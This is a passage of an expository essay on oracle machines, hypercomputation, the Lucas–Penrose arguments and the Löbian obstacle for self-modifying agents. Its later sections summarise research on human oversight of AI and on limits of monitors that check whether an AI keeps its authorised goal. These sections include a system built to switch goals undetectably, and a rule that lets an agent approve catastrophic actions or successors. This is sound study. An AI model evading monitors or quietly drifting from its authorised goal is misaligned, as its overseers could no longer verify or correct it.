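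- **From halting to Σ2.** Suppose a program p uses ∅′. Then p halts if there is a finite record of its run in which every step follows the program and every oracle answer is correct. For each yes, the record can include the halting run that makes it correct. A no is correct if the program in question is still running after every number of steps. So "p halts" has the form "there is a record such that, for every number of steps, ...", which is Σ2.

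Repeating the argument with stronger oracles gives the higher levels.

| Level | Example | Oracle that decides all sentences of this level |
|---|---|---|
| Σ1 and Π1 | PA is consistent | ∅′ |
| Σ2 and Π2 | There are infinitely many pairs of twin primes | ∅″ |
| Σ3 and Π3 | A given program halts on all but finitely many inputs | ∅‴ |

Turing's oracle answers Π2 questions, so it is as strong as ∅″. Whether one of his oracle machines prints infinitely many digits is a Π4 question.

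Every arithmetical sentence belongs to some level, but no finite number of jumps decides them all. This gives another proof that arithmetic cannot define its own truth. A formula defining arithmetical truth would belong to some level n, so ∅⁽ⁿ⁾ would decide every arithmetical sentence. But then ∅⁽ⁿ⁾ would decide ∅⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾, which is impossible.

Some uncomputable sets cannot decide the halting problem when used as oracles. In 1944 Post asked whether there is such a set whose members a program can list. Kleene and Post (1954) constructed two sets that a halting oracle can decide, but neither of which can decide the other. Albert Muchnik in 1956 and Richard Friedberg in 1957 extended their method to show that the answer to Post's question is yes. We therefore cannot determine which questions an oracle can answer just from knowing that it is uncomputable.

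### Oracle answers compared with reflection axioms

When one adds a reflection principle to a theory, a program can still list all the axioms, so an ordinary computer can check proofs in the new theory. The same is true at every stage of a progression along Kleene's notations.

One can instead turn a halting oracle's answers into axioms. Adding every true Π1 sentence to PA gives T*, the theory used to show why local reflection cannot reach all Π2 truths. Its axioms already include Con(PA), Con(PA + Con(PA)) and all later true consistency statements. But no program can list these axioms, because it could then also list every program that never halts. An ordinary computer cannot check proofs in T* either, because it cannot decide whether a Π1 sentence used as an axiom is true.

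A computer with a halting oracle can check these proofs, but T* still cannot prove its own consistency, Con(T*). Provability in T* is Σ2, so Con(T*) is a Π2 sentence. T* proves every true Σ2 sentence, so provability in T* meets the three conditions that Gödel's second theorem requires.

For every Π1 sentence θ, the proof of Turing's completeness theorem constructs a number that names a stage of the progression if and only if θ is true. A halting oracle could determine whether the number names a stage, but it could decide θ directly just as easily.

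Adding a reflection principle also requires a different kind of trust from using an oracle. It requires a reason to think the original theory is sound, while using an oracle requires trusting each answer. If the oracle wrongly reports that a program never halts, running the program for long enough will expose the mistake, but if it wrongly reports that a program halts, the mistake may never lead to a contradiction, as with PA plus "PA is inconsistent".

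### Answers that may change

An ordinary computer can do everything a halting oracle can if it is allowed to change its answers. To determine whether a program halts, the computer first answers no and then runs the program. If the program halts, the computer changes its answer to yes. It changes its answer at most once, and the last answer is always right. But if the program never halts, the computer can never report that its answer is final.

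In general, a function f is limit computable if some program produces, for each x, an endless sequence of guesses that eventually settles on f(x). Mark Gold and Hilary Putnam independently studied this kind of computation in the mid-1960s as a model of learning from experience. Joseph Shoenfield had already shown in 1959 that the limit computable functions are exactly those that a program with a halting oracle can compute. This is the limit lemma, and its proof has two directions:

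- **From an oracle to a limit.** Take a program that uses a halting oracle. At stage s, run it for s steps with a substitute oracle that answers yes only for programs that halt within s steps. The original computation of f(x) asks finitely many questions, so from some stage on the substitute answers all of them correctly. The guesses then stay at f(x).
- **From a limit to an oracle.** Take a program whose guesses settle on f(x). For s = 0, 1, 2 and so on, ask the halting oracle whether the guess ever changes after stage s. At the first no, output the current guess.

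The second direction shows that the oracle adds the information that the guess will not change again. In general, no program can compute how long to wait for the right answer. If one could, we could solve the halting problem by waiting that long.

Allowing limits of limits makes the process stronger. With up to k levels of limits, it computes exactly the functions that a program with oracle ∅⁽ᵏ⁾ can compute.

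Soare compares limit computation to a robot learning its way through a maze, a meteorologist revising a forecast as the date approaches, and a trader updating a bid every minute. The comparison is loose, because the meteorologist finds out on the day whether the forecast was right, while someone waiting to see whether a program halts may never find out.

Soare also thinks oracle machines are a better model of everyday computing than ordinary Turing machines, because most programs get data from outside, for example from the web. The model describes such programs well, but the web holds a finite amount of data at any given moment, so it does not by itself let a program solve an uncomputable problem.

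### Coin flips

A machine that prints the result of a coin flip at each step will, with probability 1, print a sequence that no program can compute. However, it prints a different sequence each time, and nobody can choose which. If a program with access to coin flips has a positive probability of deciding one fixed set A correctly, then an ordinary program can decide A too, so coin flips cannot replace an oracle for an uncomputable set.

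Suppose first that the probability is greater than 1/2. An ordinary program can then find out whether n belongs to A by simulating the randomised program on input n for every sequence of flips. *Infinite computations with random oracles* (2013) notes that a computation that halts reads only finitely many bits of its oracle, so each halting run has probability 1/2ᵏ, where k is the number of flips it reads. The ordinary program keeps one total for the probabilities of runs that answer yes and another for those that answer no, and gives the answer whose total first exceeds 1/2. That answer is correct because the wrong answer has a probability below 1/2.

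If the probability of success is positive but smaller, then by a theorem about probability, some finite sequence of initial flips raises it above 1/2. One can write those flips into the program and proceed as before. *Infinite computations with random oracles* studies the same question for idealised machines that run for infinitely many steps, which this argument does not cover because they can read every flip.

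### Could a physical device be an oracle?

Turing's remark that the oracle cannot be a machine does not rule out every physical device, because his machines follow fixed rules one step at a time. The philosopher Jack Copeland has argued that finding a physical device that works as an oracle is a serious possibility. He and Diane Proudfoot gave the name hypercomputation to computing what no Turing machine can. In *Introduction to Hypercomputation*, Copeland and Proudfoot (2000) describe Turing's oracle as a black box added to a computer and suggest that molecules or other physical systems might serve as the box. They admit that whether anyone can build one is "a big if".

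Part of the dispute is about history. Copeland and Proudfoot say that Turing and Church claimed only that a Turing machine can carry out any calculation a person could do by following rules with pencil and paper. On this reading, their claim, now known as the Church–Turing thesis, leaves open what other physical systems can do. Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges objects to Copeland and Proudfoot's use of the oracle. In *Alan Turing*, he argues that oracle machines are only partly mechanical and that Turing used them to explore what mechanical processes cannot do. An oracle is therefore not comparable to the part of a computer that reads a symbol. Copeland and Proudfoot seem right about the thesis, but this does not make Turing's oracle a proposal for a device.

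Martin Davis, a logician who had worked on uncomputable problems since the 1950s, became the main critic of hypercomputation, though he did not claim it was impossible. In *reply to Toby Ord re hypercomputation* (2004), he recalls asking in 1958 how one could ever rule out a device that computes an uncomputable function. But he argues that Turing's model covers every device that works by the known laws of physics, so the burden of proof is on those who expect a device to do more.

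In *The Myth of Hypercomputation* (2004), Davis also argues that many proposals get uncomputable results only by starting with uncomputable inputs. For instance, a neural network could solve the halting problem if the infinitely many digits of one weight encoded the answers. But someone would already need the answers to set that weight, and no known physical process can store or read a quantity with infinite precision.

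The most detailed proposal uses a rotating black hole. Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in *The Church-Turing Thesis*, explain how it would solve the halting problem. A computer on Earth runs the program and sends a signal if the program halts. An observer writes down 0, for "never halts", and travels into the black hole, changing the 0 to 1 if the signal arrives. According to István Németi and colleagues, relativity would allow the computer's endless future on Earth to pass before a certain moment on the observer's clock, after which the answer can no longer change.

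This is the same procedure as in limit computation, except that the observer reaches a time after all the guesses. If the program does not halt, the computer on Earth must keep running forever, with no limit on its memory. Copeland and Shagrir call the idea of building such a machine highly controversial. They know of no evidence that anything in the universe behaves uncomputably, but think it premature to conclude that nothing does. Davis mentions a similar black-hole scenario as an example of the kind of astounding development that would be needed.

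An uncomputable question about physics does not automatically provide an oracle either. Copeland and Shagrir describe a 2015 result about the spectral gap, a property of a material's energy levels. Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf encoded the halting problem in idealised two-dimensional lattices of atoms, so no program can determine in every case whether a lattice has a gap. A lattice may change from having no gap to having one at an arbitrarily large size, and no program can compute that size. Measuring a sample does not settle the question, because a larger sample might behave differently.

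Even if someone did build an oracle, no finite set of observations could prove that it was one. Davis (2006), in *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation*, imagines engineers unveiling a machine that they guarantee will print an uncomputable sequence. Observers will only ever see finitely many outputs, and every finite sequence is the beginning of infinitely many computable sequences as well as infinitely many uncomputable ones. An ordinary computer with a stored list of answers could have produced the same outputs.

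Logicians had already debated this point on a mailing list in 1998. One message in the thread *Church-Turing hypothesis* argued that a supposed halting oracle would be indistinguishable in practice from a very clever program whose method nobody knew. Joe Shipman (1998) replied in the same thread that we trust ordinary computers because a well-tested physical theory explains why they work, not only because of their outputs. If such a theory implied that some device computes an uncomputable function, we could trust that device for the same reason. Timothy Chow (2004), in a message also called *The Myth of Hypercomputation*, generally agreed with Davis but pointed out that even counting the marbles in a jar depends on assumptions about physics.

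Shipman's reply shows that one could have good reason to believe that a device is an oracle. But while one can repeat an ordinary computation on another machine, or in principle by hand, there is no general way to repeat the oracle's work when it reports that a program never halts. Only finitely many measurements of limited precision would have tested the physical theory, which could fit them all and still be wrong about the device. Davis concedes that our inability to verify a hypercomputer would not show that none exists, but thinks it would make one less useful. A mathematician who used such a device to settle a Π1 sentence would be relying on a prediction of physics and would not have a proof.

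## Whether human judgment goes beyond formal systems

A person, as well as a device, could supply what a formal system lacks, and some philosophers and physicists have argued that people already do something no machine can. A consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency, yet a mathematician looking at it from outside often seems able to see that it is consistent.

### Intuition and ingenuity

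In the 1939 paper that introduced oracles, Turing also asked what a person adds to a formal system. He described mathematical reasoning as a combination of intuition and ingenuity. Intuition, in his sense, is making spontaneous judgments that do not come from conscious reasoning, such as the judgment that every positive integer factors into primes in only one way. Ingenuity is arranging propositions, and perhaps diagrams, so that nobody can seriously doubt the intuitive steps that remain. A proof of unique factorisation still relies on intuitive judgments, but they are less open to criticism than the original one.

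A formal logic reduces the need for intuition, because people judge its rules once and then apply them mechanically. Before Gödel, some hoped that a finite list of rules could replace intuition altogether. Since it can't, Turing asked how little intuition would be enough if ingenuity were unlimited. A machine with unlimited time needs no ingenuity, because it can search through every proof. In a progression of theories, intuition is still needed to recognise that a number is an ordinal notation and so names a genuine stage.

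Turing did not regard intuition as mechanical, and no program can list exactly the numbers that are notations. But he wrote that intuitive judgments are "often but by no means invariably correct", which could also describe the output of a program that guesses well. Welch's *Some Reflections on Alan Turing’s Centenary* quotes a 1949 interview in which Turing said he expected computers to enter the fields of the human intellect and "eventually compete on equal terms".

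### The Lucas argument

In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued that Gödel's theorem shows the mind is not a machine. Ernest Nagel and James Newman had published a similar argument in 1956. It concerns an idealised mathematician, who has unlimited time and memory and makes no slips:

1. Suppose a machine produces exactly the sentences that the mathematician can prove. These are the theorems of some formal system F.
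2. If F is consistent, its Gödel sentence G is true, but F does not prove it.
3. The mathematician can see that F is consistent, and so that G is true.
4. The mathematician can therefore prove something that F cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

The system in step 1 has to be the one whose theorems are the mathematician's conclusions. *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument*, on the website Reducing Suffering, describes another way to turn a machine into a formal system, which treats the machine's initial conditions as axioms and its rules of change as rules of inference. For a brain, the theorems of this system would describe brain states. The system could be consistent even if the person believed a contradiction, so its consistency is not what step 3 requires.

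Step 3 is the weakest. Hilary Putnam had already objected to Nagel and Newman in 1960 that, for an arbitrary system F, one can prove only that G is true if F is consistent. Stern points out in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* that F proves this conditional too. The mathematician can therefore establish G, which F cannot prove, only by knowing that F is consistent.

Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, shows how much this requires. Let F be PA with the Riemann hypothesis as an extra axiom. The hypothesis is equivalent to a Π1 sentence, so F is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true. When Koellner wrote, nobody knew whether the hypothesis was true, so nobody knew whether F was consistent. Mathematicians would learn that F is consistent from a proof of the hypothesis, not by looking at F. A mind that could tell of every system whether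 it was consistent could settle every Π1 sentence, as a halting oracle can, and an argument that assumes people have this ability assumes its own conclusion.

One could limit step 3 to systems that the mathematician knows to be sound. The argument is then valid, but it shows only that the mathematician is not a machine whose soundness the mathematician can prove. Paul Benacerraf suggested in 1967 that a person might be a machine without being able to find out which one. The physicist Roger Penrose revived the Lucas argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and later stated its conclusion in this limited form, that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound algorithm". Koellner accepts that conclusion, which leaves open the possibility that mathematicians use a sound algorithm whose soundness they cannot prove.

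A machine can also perform the reflection step that is supposed to set people apart. A short program can take any system F, write down Con(F), and add it as an axiom. Like Lucas, the program can then accept a sentence that another machine cannot prove, provided it has reason to trust that machine's system. It can never finish doing this for its own system, because each new axiom produces a new system that needs its own consistency statement. A program that keeps revising its axioms by a rule is still a program, so Gödel's theorem applies to the whole list of sentences it will ever accept. No mechanical rule finds every valid way to extend the axioms, and nobody has shown that people can find them all.

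### Penrose's second argument

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose gave a new argument that does not require anyone to check that F is consistent. Penrose restated it in a 1996 reply to critics. Let "I am F" mean that F proves exactly the sentences I can prove, and let F′ be F with "I am F" as an extra axiom. A mathematician can then reason as follows:

1. Everything I can prove is true. So if I am F, then F is sound.
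2. If I am F, then F′ is sound too, because its extra axiom is true.
3. So if I am F, the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and F′ does not prove it.
4. I have now proved "if I am F, then the Gödel sentence of F′ is true".
5. If I am F, then F proves whatever I can prove, including the sentence in step 4. Since F′ has the axiom "I am F", it proves its own Gödel sentence.
6. This contradicts step 3, so I am not F.

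F could be any system, so no formal system matches the mathematician. This argument is cleverer than the Lucas argument because the soundness of F follows from the supposition "I am F" itself.

The argument relies on two principles: whatever a person can prove is true, and whatever the person has just proved counts as provable. Stern recalls that John Myhill and Richard Montague showed these principles to be inconsistent if they apply to sentences about provability itself. The proof follows the same reasoning as Halbach's proof about local reflection, using a sentence D equivalent to "I cannot prove D". The first principle implies D, so I have just proved D. By the second principle, D is then provable, which contradicts D. Anything can be proved from inconsistent premises, including "I am F".

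Stern credits David Chalmers and Stewart Shapiro with noticing earlier that Penrose's premises are inconsistent. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), Chalmers says the natural position for a defender of AI is that some sound system captures our reasoning but cannot prove its own soundness. Penrose's argument rules this out only if people can safely assert their own soundness in full generality, and the paradox about D gives a reason to doubt that they can.

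Stern finds that rescuing the argument through a more careful use of the word "true" would require three further principles: that every sentence implies its own truth, that whatever follows from truths is true, and that truth behaves normally for sentences of arithmetic. These three are inconsistent too. Limiting the principles about truth and provability to sentences without the word "true" does not help, because a version of D still produces a contradiction.

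Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, examines Penrose's argument in DTK, a formal theory in which sentences about truth and provability can themselves be true or provable. The argument is invalid in DTK. The theory neither proves nor refutes that the mind is a machine, even when stronger principles about provability are added.

Stern does construct a valid argument against mechanism in another family of theories of truth. In these theories the liar sentence, which is equivalent to "this sentence is not true", is neither true nor false. "The liar sentence holds or it does not" is therefore not true either, although ordinary logic proves it. If everything the mind can prove is true, the mind cannot prove this sentence, so it does not match any formal system that uses ordinary logic. Stern finds the argument unconvincing because it relies on an oddity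 of the theory. It would also rule out any mind that accepted ordinary logic, even one with an oracle, so it has little to do with machines.

Feferman's 1995 review, *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, deals mainly with the first part of *Shadows of the Mind*, where Penrose argues from logic, and it identifies more elementary mistakes. Penrose sometimes uses "sound" to mean that a system proves no false Π1 sentences, which is equivalent to consistency, and sometimes to mean that it proves no false sentence of arithmetic. The conclusion that the Gödel sentence G is true requires only consistency. Penrose held that people recognise a system as sound by understanding what its axioms are about. Feferman replied that they can also show it to be consistent by reducing it to a system they have more reason to trust. He did not think the technical errors alone defeated Penrose's case. He too found it extremely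 implausible that the mind works like a computer, but Penrose's argument did not strengthen that belief.

### Gödel's disjunction

In his 1951 lecture, Gödel drew the weaker conclusion that either no machine can match the human mind in mathematics, or some problems about the whole-number solutions of equations are absolutely unsolvable, or both. A problem is absolutely unsolvable if people could not settle it in any system whose axioms they could come to accept.

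To prove this, suppose the theorems of F are exactly what the idealised mind can prove. This mind proves only truths, so F is sound. By Gödel's first theorem, some true sentence has no proof in F, so the mind cannot prove it. The mind cannot refute it either, because its negation is false.

Koellner calls this Gödel's disjunction and follows William Reinhardt in proving it formally. The proof uses PA together with axioms for truth and for what the idealised mind can prove. Those axioms are generous to Lucas and Penrose. For example, they grant that the mind knows every logical truth, although most are too long for anyone to read. They also avoid the paradox about D by restricting how sentences can refer to what the mind can prove. Even so, three results show how little follows about machines:

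- The axioms refute the claim that there is a particular machine which the mind can know itself to be.
- They are consistent with the mind being a machine, as Reinhardt proved.
- They are even consistent with the mind knowing that it is some machine, as Timothy Carlson proved in 2000.

A person could be a machine even if they cannot know "I am this machine". Gödel recognised this. He believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that no problem is absolutely unsolvable, but he thought that proving this would first require solving paradoxes like the one about D. Koellner and Stern both question the idea of everything an idealised mind could prove. If that idea makes no clear sense, we can conclude little about actual people from the disjunction.

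### What AI mathematics changes

Feferman also claimed that mathematicians use heuristics, insight and inspiration rather than searching through all possible proofs, and that machines "cannot share with us" the understanding this requires. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge produced with Claude is strong evidence against this, because nobody could have reached a proof of 17 million lines by listing all proofs in order. If Claude contributed without understanding anything, then understanding is not necessary for contributing to a proof of this kind.

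The proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not help decide between the two halves of Gödel's disjunction. Because the proof is in Lean, it shows that a formal system can prove the hypothesis, which removes one candidate for an absolutely unsolvable problem. It does not show that there are no such problems, or that a machine could prove everything people can. The same would be true if people had found the proof without AI. Feferman notes that most everyday mathematics already fits into fairly weak formal systems.

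### People as oracles for AI systems

Recent work on overseeing AI uses oracles in a more modest way. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, treat an AI system as an oracle machine and the person who oversees it as the oracle. They distinguish three arrangements, which they illustrate with a program that plans a driver's route:

- In trivial monitoring, the program proposes one route and the driver can only accept or reject it.
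- In endpoint action, the program offers several routes and the driver's choice is the final output.
- In involved interaction, the program keeps consulting the driver, for example about where to travel and how often to stop, and computes further after each answer.

Involved interaction can solve the most problems with a given person, because the machine can use each answer to choose its next question. The model does not assume that the person's answers are uncomputable or correct. If a program could compute them, an ordinary computer could do everything the person and machine do together. Chiodo and colleagues list fatigue, stress and too much trust in the machine among the ways oversight can fail. They also note that people "do not operate like abstract oracles". For example, a person can manage twenty yes-or-no questions, but not a single choice among the 2²⁰ (more than a million) possible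 combinations of answers.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) models human judgment as an oracle that randomly answers yes or no, with some probability of yes for each question. Search results, sensor readings or another program's output can replace the person in the model. Repeated answers are independent, so if the oracle is usually right, asking it many times and taking the majority answer would almost certainly give the right one. This would not work as well with a real person, who may remember the first answer or make the same mistake each time.

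Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that human judgment is a structural requirement of AI systems that serve human purposes. They start from Turing's observation that adding a consistency axiom is mechanical but recognising valid notations is not, then prove two limits on checking whether an AI system still pursues its authorised goal.

One limit comes from missing information. Suppose two runs of a system leave identical records, but the system kept to its goal in only one of them. A monitor that reads only the record must give the same verdict on both, so it is wrong about one. For example, a reference in a bibliography can look the same whether or not the cited paper exists, and finding out requires searching the literature. The proof does not assume the monitor is a computer, so it also applies to a person who reads only the record. A program that can search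 the literature would do better than that person.

The other limit comes from the halting problem. For any program P, one can build a system that simulates P and switches to a different goal if P halts. No algorithm can tell, for every such system, whether it will keep its goal forever. An oracle that could tell would also solve the halting problem. Li and colleagues acknowledge that using a person as such an oracle "requires a separate argument" but do not give one.

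So some answers have to come from outside the given rules or records, but neither result shows that they have to come from people. Li and colleagues accept that programs can do much of the checking. They argue for human judgment because a system that serves human purposes needs people or institutions to decide what those purposes are. That is a reasonable view about who should be in charge, but it does not follow from Gödel or Turing, and it does not show that people are good at checking.

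Li and colleagues therefore include the checker's reliability in their model. Suppose an AI agent has at least a 95 percent chance of completing each step correctly, provided the earlier steps were correct. Its chance of completing 13 steps correctly may then be as low as 51 percent. A check that repairs 99 percent of faulty results and never spoils a correct one reduces the risk of failure from at most 49 percent to less than half a percent. The calculation is the same whether a person or a program does the checking. Actual reviewers sometimes miss errors or change correct answers to wrong ones. Li and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone.

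## Self-trust in agents that reason by proof or by probability

An AI system that can rewrite its own code, or build another system to continue its work, has to decide whether to trust the result. It usually can't check the new system's decisions in advance, because a successor worth building will find plans that its builder would have missed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem for agents that rely on formal proof in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a 2013 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They say that a design "tiles" if an agent with that design would approve successors with the same design.

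### An agent that acts only on proofs

The agent has a goal G and reasons in a theory T that contains PA. It takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action achieves G. One possible action is to build a successor that also reasons in T and follows the same rule.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also require that the agent be able to approve the successor without working out what the successor will do. They call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The agent may use only general facts, such as that the successor never acts without a proof.

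Write safe(b) for "action b achieves G". The agent reads the successor's code and reasons as follows:

1. The successor takes an action b only if it has found a proof of safe(b) in T. So T proves "if the successor takes b, then □safe(b)".
2. To approve the successor, the agent needs T to prove "if the successor takes b, then safe(b)", for every b.
3. Line 1 would give line 2 if T also proved □safe(b) → safe(b).
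4. By Löb's theorem, T proves □safe(b) → safe(b) only for those actions b that it can already prove safe.

So the agent would have to prove the successor's actions safe one by one, which the Vingean principle rules out. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, prevents the agent from approving the successor even when it can see that the successor is exactly as careful as it is. Explicit reflection does not help, because the agent has to decide before the successor has produced any proofs.

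Similar problems arise without self-modification. Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes a machine that may act once it has verified a sentence A. Its assistant, which reasons in the same theory, reports a proof of A. The machine now knows □A (that A is provable) but not A, so it has to check the proof line by line, even though it knows the check will succeed. It may also have a short proof that a proof of A exists, while the proof of A is astronomically long.

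Weaver shows that the easy remedy of letting the machine act on □A whenever it may act on A is not enough. The machine might prove "A or □A" without being able to prove either half, and then it may not act, although it could act on a proof of either one. It might also prove that A(n) is provable for every n, without being able to prove "for every n, A(n)". No consistent theory containing PA always allows the step from the first statement to the second, since it would then prove its own consistency.

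### Must the agent prove that its logic is sound?

One objection is that the obstacle rests on a misreading of Löb's theorem. Anyone who acts on a conclusion already relies on their logic, without having derived that reliance from the logic itself. On this view, the belief that T is sound concerns the relation between T's symbols and the world, so it belongs outside T. An agent with this belief can accept proofs in T from any source, including a successor.

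The belief matters only if it changes what the agent does. If the agent still needs a proof in T before it acts, the derivation above applies whatever the agent believes. If the belief allows the agent to act on □safe(b), the agent is in effect using a stronger system, T plus "T is sound". It can then approve a successor that uses T alone, but not one that shares the extra belief.

If the successor does nothing except prove theorems in T, its other beliefs do not matter. But if it will have to approve a successor of its own, it needs the extra belief too, and the problem returns one generation later.

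### Trust that runs out

The stronger system in that reply is the next stage of a progression. Let T₀ be PA, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ with its uniform reflection principle added. An agent that reasons in T₅ can use the axiom that whatever T₄ proves safe is safe, which supplies the missing line 3, so it can approve a successor that reasons in T₄. That successor can approve one that reasons in T₃, and so on down to the fifth successor, which reasons in T₀, or PA alone, and cannot approve another agent that uses all of PA. It could approve one that uses a finite part of PA, since PA proves uniform reflection for each such part, but that agent would again be weaker than the one that approved it.

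Starting with a stronger theory does not prevent the decline. Let T_ω contain all the theories Tₙ. An agent with T_ω can approve a successor with any Tₙ, but it has to choose a particular n, and the chain then has n generations left. Every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so every such chain ends.

Each generation is also worse at mathematics than the one before. T₁ proves Goodstein's theorem, for example, but T₀ does not.

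### A sequence with no last theory

One could try to avoid the decline with an endless sequence of equally strong theories S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on. Each Sₙ consists of PA and axioms stating that whatever Sₙ₊₁ proves is true. An agent using S₀ could approve one using S₁, which could approve one using S₂, and so on forever.

All these theories are inconsistent. Suppose PA proves that every Sₙ is inconsistent. Each Sₙ contains PA, so it proves that Sₙ₊₁ proves 0 = 1. Sₙ then proves 0 = 1 by its special axioms. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves "if PA proves that every Sₙ is inconsistent, then every Sₙ is inconsistent". By Löb's theorem, PA proves that every Sₙ is inconsistent, so by the same argument each Sₙ proves 0 = 1.

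Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repair the sequence by making the special axioms of Sₙ apply only if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF set theory. If ZF is consistent, every n meets this condition, and a computation confirms it for any particular n, so each agent can still approve the next. But none of the theories can prove that every n meets the condition, and this keeps them consistent.

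The drawback is that every theory in the sequence proves a false statement, that ZF is inconsistent. The proof is the argument above with "0 = 1" replaced by "ZF is inconsistent". Sₙ proves that Sₙ₊₁ proves "ZF is inconsistent". If n codes a contradiction in ZF, then ZF is inconsistent, and if it does not, the special axioms apply and give the same conclusion. An agent that uses one of these theories might search for a contradiction in set theory and make plans that depend on finding one.

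### Parametric and model polymorphism

The same paper describes another repair, parametric polymorphism, which Benja Fallenstein devised. It adds to PA a constant k, which stands for a number whose value the axioms leave open. Call the new theory K. For each formula φ, K has the axiom:

If k > 0 and K proves φ, then φ holds with k − 1 in place of k.

The agent now takes an action only if K proves that the action keeps everything safe for the next k steps. Suppose it considers building a successor that uses K and the same rule. If k is 0, there is nothing to prove. If k is greater than 0, building the successor takes one step, which the agent can prove safe directly. The successor then acts only if K proves that its action is safe for the next k steps. By the new axiom, that action is safe for k − 1 steps. Adding the first step gives k safe steps, so the agent can approve a successor with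 exactly the same theory.

K is consistent because its axioms are true of the ordinary numbers whatever k stands for. If k is 0, the new axioms are trivially true. Suppose the axioms are true when k is n. Then everything K proves is true when k is n, which is what the new axioms require when k is n + 1. By induction, K's theorems hold for every value of k. People who know this can conclude that an approved action is safe for any number of steps.

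The agent itself cannot draw that conclusion or even prove that k is greater than 0. It is also unclear what k would mean to an agent that used K to think about the world. The 2013 paper presents both repairs as technically overcoming the obstacle, but not as realistic designs.

In *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a related method, model polymorphism, in the proof assistant HOL4, a program that checks formal proofs step by step in a logic called HOL. They built a mathematical model of HOL within HOL and ensured that a sentence φ means the same inside the model as outside it. Whatever HOL proves is true in the model, so they could derive "if HOL proves φ, then φ".

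By Gödel's second theorem, HOL cannot prove that it has such a model unless it is inconsistent. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore assumed a large cardinal, an infinite size so great that the usual axioms of set theory do not imply that it exists. Model polymorphism, which they intended for systems that replace themselves, required an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals. Their work shows that this kind of reflection is possible in a working proof assistant, but relying on it requires accepting assumptions much stronger than HOL.

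### Changing the condition for action

Weaver instead changes what the agent must establish before it acts. The proposal adds a predicate to a theory for assertible sentences, those with a perfect rational justification. One axiom, called capture, states that if A holds, then A is assertible. The converse, called release, is left out because it would imply that every justification is correct, including any that relied on release itself. The logic is intuitionistic, so it does not assume "A or not A" for sentences about assertibility.

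These omissions prevent a version of the liar paradox. Let L be equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L held, capture would make it assertible, contradicting L, so L is false. With release, "L is assertible" would imply L. Since L is false, it would then not be assertible, which would make L true. Without release, the argument stops before this contradiction.

Weaver's theory proves that all its own theorems are assertible. It also proves that its consistency is assertible, which Gödel's theorem allows because the theory does not prove the consistency statement itself. An agent that may act when A is assertible can now handle all of Weaver's examples. It can infer from □A that A is assertible. It can infer the same from "A or □A", using capture for the case where A holds. If A(n) is provable for every n, then every A(n) is assertible, and an axiom makes "for every n, A(n)" assertible too.

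The agent still cannot infer that A is true. Weaver proves that if the original theory is sound, the enlarged theory never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible. Designers who already trust the original theory therefore have a reason to trust the agent, but the agent cannot use that reason itself. *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness* (Weaver, 2025) adds a truth predicate that can apply to sentences about truth. Because sentences that refer to their own truth do not always have a clear meaning, the paper also adds a predicate for meaningfulness.

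*Working through a small tiling result*, a 2025 essay, changes the condition in a simpler way. It adapts a toy problem from *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, in which people ask a program whether it wants chocolate and whether it accepts another program Y as its successor. The programmer wants every program in every chain of successors to accept the chocolate. A program is called good if every chain that starts with it has this property. A program that accepts Y whenever T proves Y good cannot prove itself good, because it would need to prove □good(Y) → good(Y) for every Y. For a Y that refuses chocolate, this would amount to proving that T is consistent.

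The essay therefore redefines a good program as one that accepts the chocolate and accepts only successors that T proves good in the same sense. A program that accepts Y exactly when T proves Y good now meets the definition trivially, so it accepts its own copy. If T is sound, every later program will still take the chocolate, but again only an outsider who trusts T can conclude this. The solution is also brittle, because the program rejects a successor that looks for a proof that a proof of goodness exists, even though such a successor is equally safe if T is sound.

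Wei Dai proposed another rule for the same problem. Program X accepts Y if PA proves that Y always accepts chocolate and that Y accepts only successors that X would accept. X passes this test. But X would reject Y if Y had better methods of proof and could recognise safe programs that X rejects.

A slightly different relaxation approves every action. Suppose an action is acceptable if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable. Then, for any action b, T proves "if T proves that b is acceptable, then b is acceptable". By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves that b is acceptable, even if b is catastrophic.

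### Probabilities of one's own probabilities

An agent that acts on probabilities does not need certainty about its successor. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, though he did not prove that any probabilistic agent tiles. Such an agent still needs beliefs about its own beliefs, which can also lead to paradoxes.

In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász considered an agent whose language contains a symbol P for the agent's own probabilities. They showed that one can assign probabilities to all its sentences so that, for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

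If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1

The agent is therefore certain of each of its probabilities to within any margin, however small, but need not know the exact value.

Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P(G) < 1/2", where P(G) is the agent's probability for G. If P(G) were below 1/2, the agent would be certain of that, and so certain of G, which would make P(G) equal to 1. If P(G) were above 1/2, the agent would be certain that G is false, which would make P(G) equal to 0. Both cases are contradictory, so P(G) is exactly 1/2. The agent is certain that P(G) is extremely close to 1/2, but assigns probability 1/2 to its being slightly below 1/2.

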